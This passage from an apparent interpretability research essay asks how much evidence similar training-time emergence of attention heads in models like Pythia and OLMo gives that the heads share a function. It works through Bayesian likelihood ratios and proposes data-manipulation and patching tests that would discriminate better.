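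The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Trott's score is an average over many sentences for one simple kind of head. Baherwani and colleagues measure when a model gets one prompt right, which depends on several heads and on whether the right token becomes more likely than its closest competitor. A small difference between two seeds can delay this by many checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues report that their findings also hold with several prompts. Trott's choice of checkpoints also makes late variation hard to see, since 12 of the 16 are at or before step 1,000. *Start Making Sense(s)* examines nine seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints, and it would be useful to study previous-token heads the same way.

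### How much similar timing should raise confidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In its odds form, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{same} \mid \text{similar timing})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{similar timing})} = \frac{P(\text{similar timing} \mid \text{same})}{P(\text{similar timing} \mid \text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

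where "same" means that two components have the same function and "different" means that they don't. The last fraction is the odds before anyone looks at the timing. The fraction in the middle, the likelihood ratio, determines how far the odds move.

In two examples with invented numbers, the odds that two components have the same function start at 1 to 1, and components with the same function have similar timing 95% of the time.

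- If components with different functions have similar timing 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The probability that the functions match rises from 50% to 54%.
- If components with different functions have similar timing only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. The probability rises from 50% to 83%.

The observation is the same in both cases, and so is its probability if the functions match. The cases differ in how often unrelated components would show similar timing anyway. Trott's correlations of 0.99 and 0.95 come from components that pass the same test, so they bear on how likely similar timing is when the functions match. To use them as evidence, we also need to know how likely similar timing is among unrelated components, and Trott's study has no comparison with other kinds of head.

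There is reason to think that components with different functions often have similar training trajectories. Within the Pythia family, previous-token, induction, successor, name-mover and copy suppression heads all emerge within a few billion tokens of one another. Van der Wal and colleagues found that much else starts to change around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens), including accuracy on multiple-choice questions and how much information the models' internal states contain about parts of speech, syntax and sentiment. Knowing only that two components in different Pythia models both emerged at about 2 billion tokens would therefore leave many possible functions for each.

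High correlations are also easy to get. Suppose that one head's score jumps from 0 to 1 at step 1,000, and another's does so at the next checkpoint in Trott's set. The two curves are equal at the first 11 checkpoints and the last four, so their correlation is 0.86, although one head may have emerged long after the other. Trott's correlations are higher, so they do provide some information about the curves' shape. But van der Wal and colleagues report average correlations of 0.94, 0.98 and 0.99 between model sizes for three measures of the models' internal representations, each combining seven language tasks, so a correlation of 0.95 between sizes is not unusual for these models.

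Trott could easily make the missing comparison by correlating the previous-token curve of one model with the induction or successor curve of another. A correlation of 0.95 between two previous-token curves would be fairly good evidence of a shared function if that result were 0.5, but almost no evidence if it were 0.93.

### What sets the timing

Different functions might develop together because a shared external factor affects their timing. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn common tasks before rare ones. All Pythia models train on the same data, so each task is equally common for all of them, and they learn it at a similar time. Van der Wal and colleagues point to another shared factor, the learning rate, which rises until about step 2,000 and then declines. Their measure of how fast the models' representations change roughly follows this schedule, which could speed up or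 delay the development of many functions at once.

Aoyama and colleagues show how strongly the training settings affect induction heads. They trained small models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences in each update) and different context sizes (the number of tokens in each sequence). They then fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction heads begin to form:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

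where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the context size. The token counts that the formula predicts had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed ones, in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The size of the model made no significant difference, and repeating six of the settings with two more seeds gave nearly the same timings.

According to the formula, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 sequences cuts the number of updates before induction heads form to about 28% of what it was. Each update contains 32 times as much text, so the model sees almost nine times as many tokens before the heads form. The heads therefore emerge earlier if we count updates but later if we count tokens, so a claim that two components "emerge at the same time" is incomplete without the unit.

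Similar developmental trajectories also add little evidence that two heads passing the same functional test use the same algorithm. A developmental trajectory is a head's score on that test at successive checkpoints. Suppose two heads pass the induction test using different algorithms. Both algorithms would help the model with the same repeated text, so training would probably reward both from about the same point, and their trajectories would be similar. The likelihood ratio between the same-algorithm and different-algorithm hypotheses is therefore close to 1, though it may be higher for distinguishing induction heads from, say, successor heads.

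Timing is more useful when the alternatives develop at different times. In OLMo 1B, attention sinks spread about ten times later than induction heads formed. If a researcher is trying to tell whether a head in OLMo is an attention sink or an induction head, its development before 30 billion tokens would be good evidence that it is an induction head. An attention test would settle the question more directly, though.

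### Developmental evidence that would discriminate better

A researcher could change the training data and see whether both components respond in the same way. Aoyama and colleagues did this for induction heads, training 60 small models on artificial text. They varied how often a token reappears and how reliably the token that followed it the first time follows it again. When this reliability was 10%, no induction heads formed, however often tokens reappeared. When one token in ten completed such a repetition, the heads formed once reliability reached 30%.

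Two heads in different architectures may both seem to be induction heads. If both form when repetition is reliable and neither forms when it is unreliable, a shared learning-rate schedule is a much less plausible explanation than it is for two similar curves. A head that helps complete familiar phrases would be less likely to follow this pattern. The test distinguishes functions better than algorithms, because any method of copying repeated text depends on having repeated text to copy.

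The order in which functions emerge is another possibility. Kendiukhov's review describes previous-token heads as forming before the induction heads that use them. A mathematical analysis in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* finds that in a simplified transformer whose weights start at zero, the three parameters that make up an induction head always emerge in the same order. Xu's three models differ greatly in when their attention sinks spread, but induction and previous-token heads came first in all of them.

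The order in which two models acquire functions is weak evidence if it involves only two functions, since the models would agree half the time by chance. Four functions have 24 possible orders, so chance agreement would be much less likely. But the orders aren't random, and if common or easy tasks come first in every model, two models could acquire their functions in the same order and still carry them out by different means. The order is most informative when one function needs the output of another, as induction heads usually need previous-token heads.

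Researchers can test that dependence directly, and this is probably the strongest kind of developmental evidence. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of a model that had just learned a task and imposed them on the previous checkpoint, which couldn't yet do the task. Together, the patterns from the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the missing performance. On the repetition task, the model needed both a head that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the token it should copy.

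Running the same intervention on two models could show that both depend on heads that pass the previous-token test, which can't be determined from timing alone. A model that copies text without previous-token heads could have the same trajectory but should respond differently to the intervention. The checkpoints in this experiment are at most 1,000 steps apart, so the rest of the network was nearly ready when the researchers added the patterns. A more convincing test would prevent a precursor from forming throughout training and check whether the later function still develops in either model.

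### What different timing shows

In the first of the two invented examples, it is reasonable to conclude that two components do different things if they emerge at different times. Only 5% of pairs with the same function emerge at different times, against 20% of pairs with different functions, so different timing divides the odds that two components share a function by four. Similar timing would barely change those odds.

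But that relies on the 95%, which may be realistic for a simple attention score in runs with identical settings but is much too high for models that were trained differently. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues implies large shifts in timing for heads that pass the same induction test, and OLMo's induction heads seem to form several times later than Pythia's. Even with identical settings, Baherwani and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds acquired the same capability at widely different points. If components with the same function have similar timing half the time, and other components do 45% of the time, a timing mismatch multiplies the odds that two components share a function by 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91, which is little reason to reject a match that functional tests support.

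Differences in timing can still be informative about the models. Trott argues that a divergence is most useful when it accompanies some other difference, as when larger models develop previous-token heads earlier. Such patterns don't always extend to more complex behaviour. Tigges and colleagues found that models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned indirect object identification fastest, while the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion, learned it about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

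A mismatch can also show researchers what to investigate. Suppose a function appears late in one model, long after the model's previous-token heads formed. Something else must have delayed the function, or the model may have found a way to compute it without those heads. Path patching could distinguish these possibilities, and only the second would be a difference in what the circuit computes.
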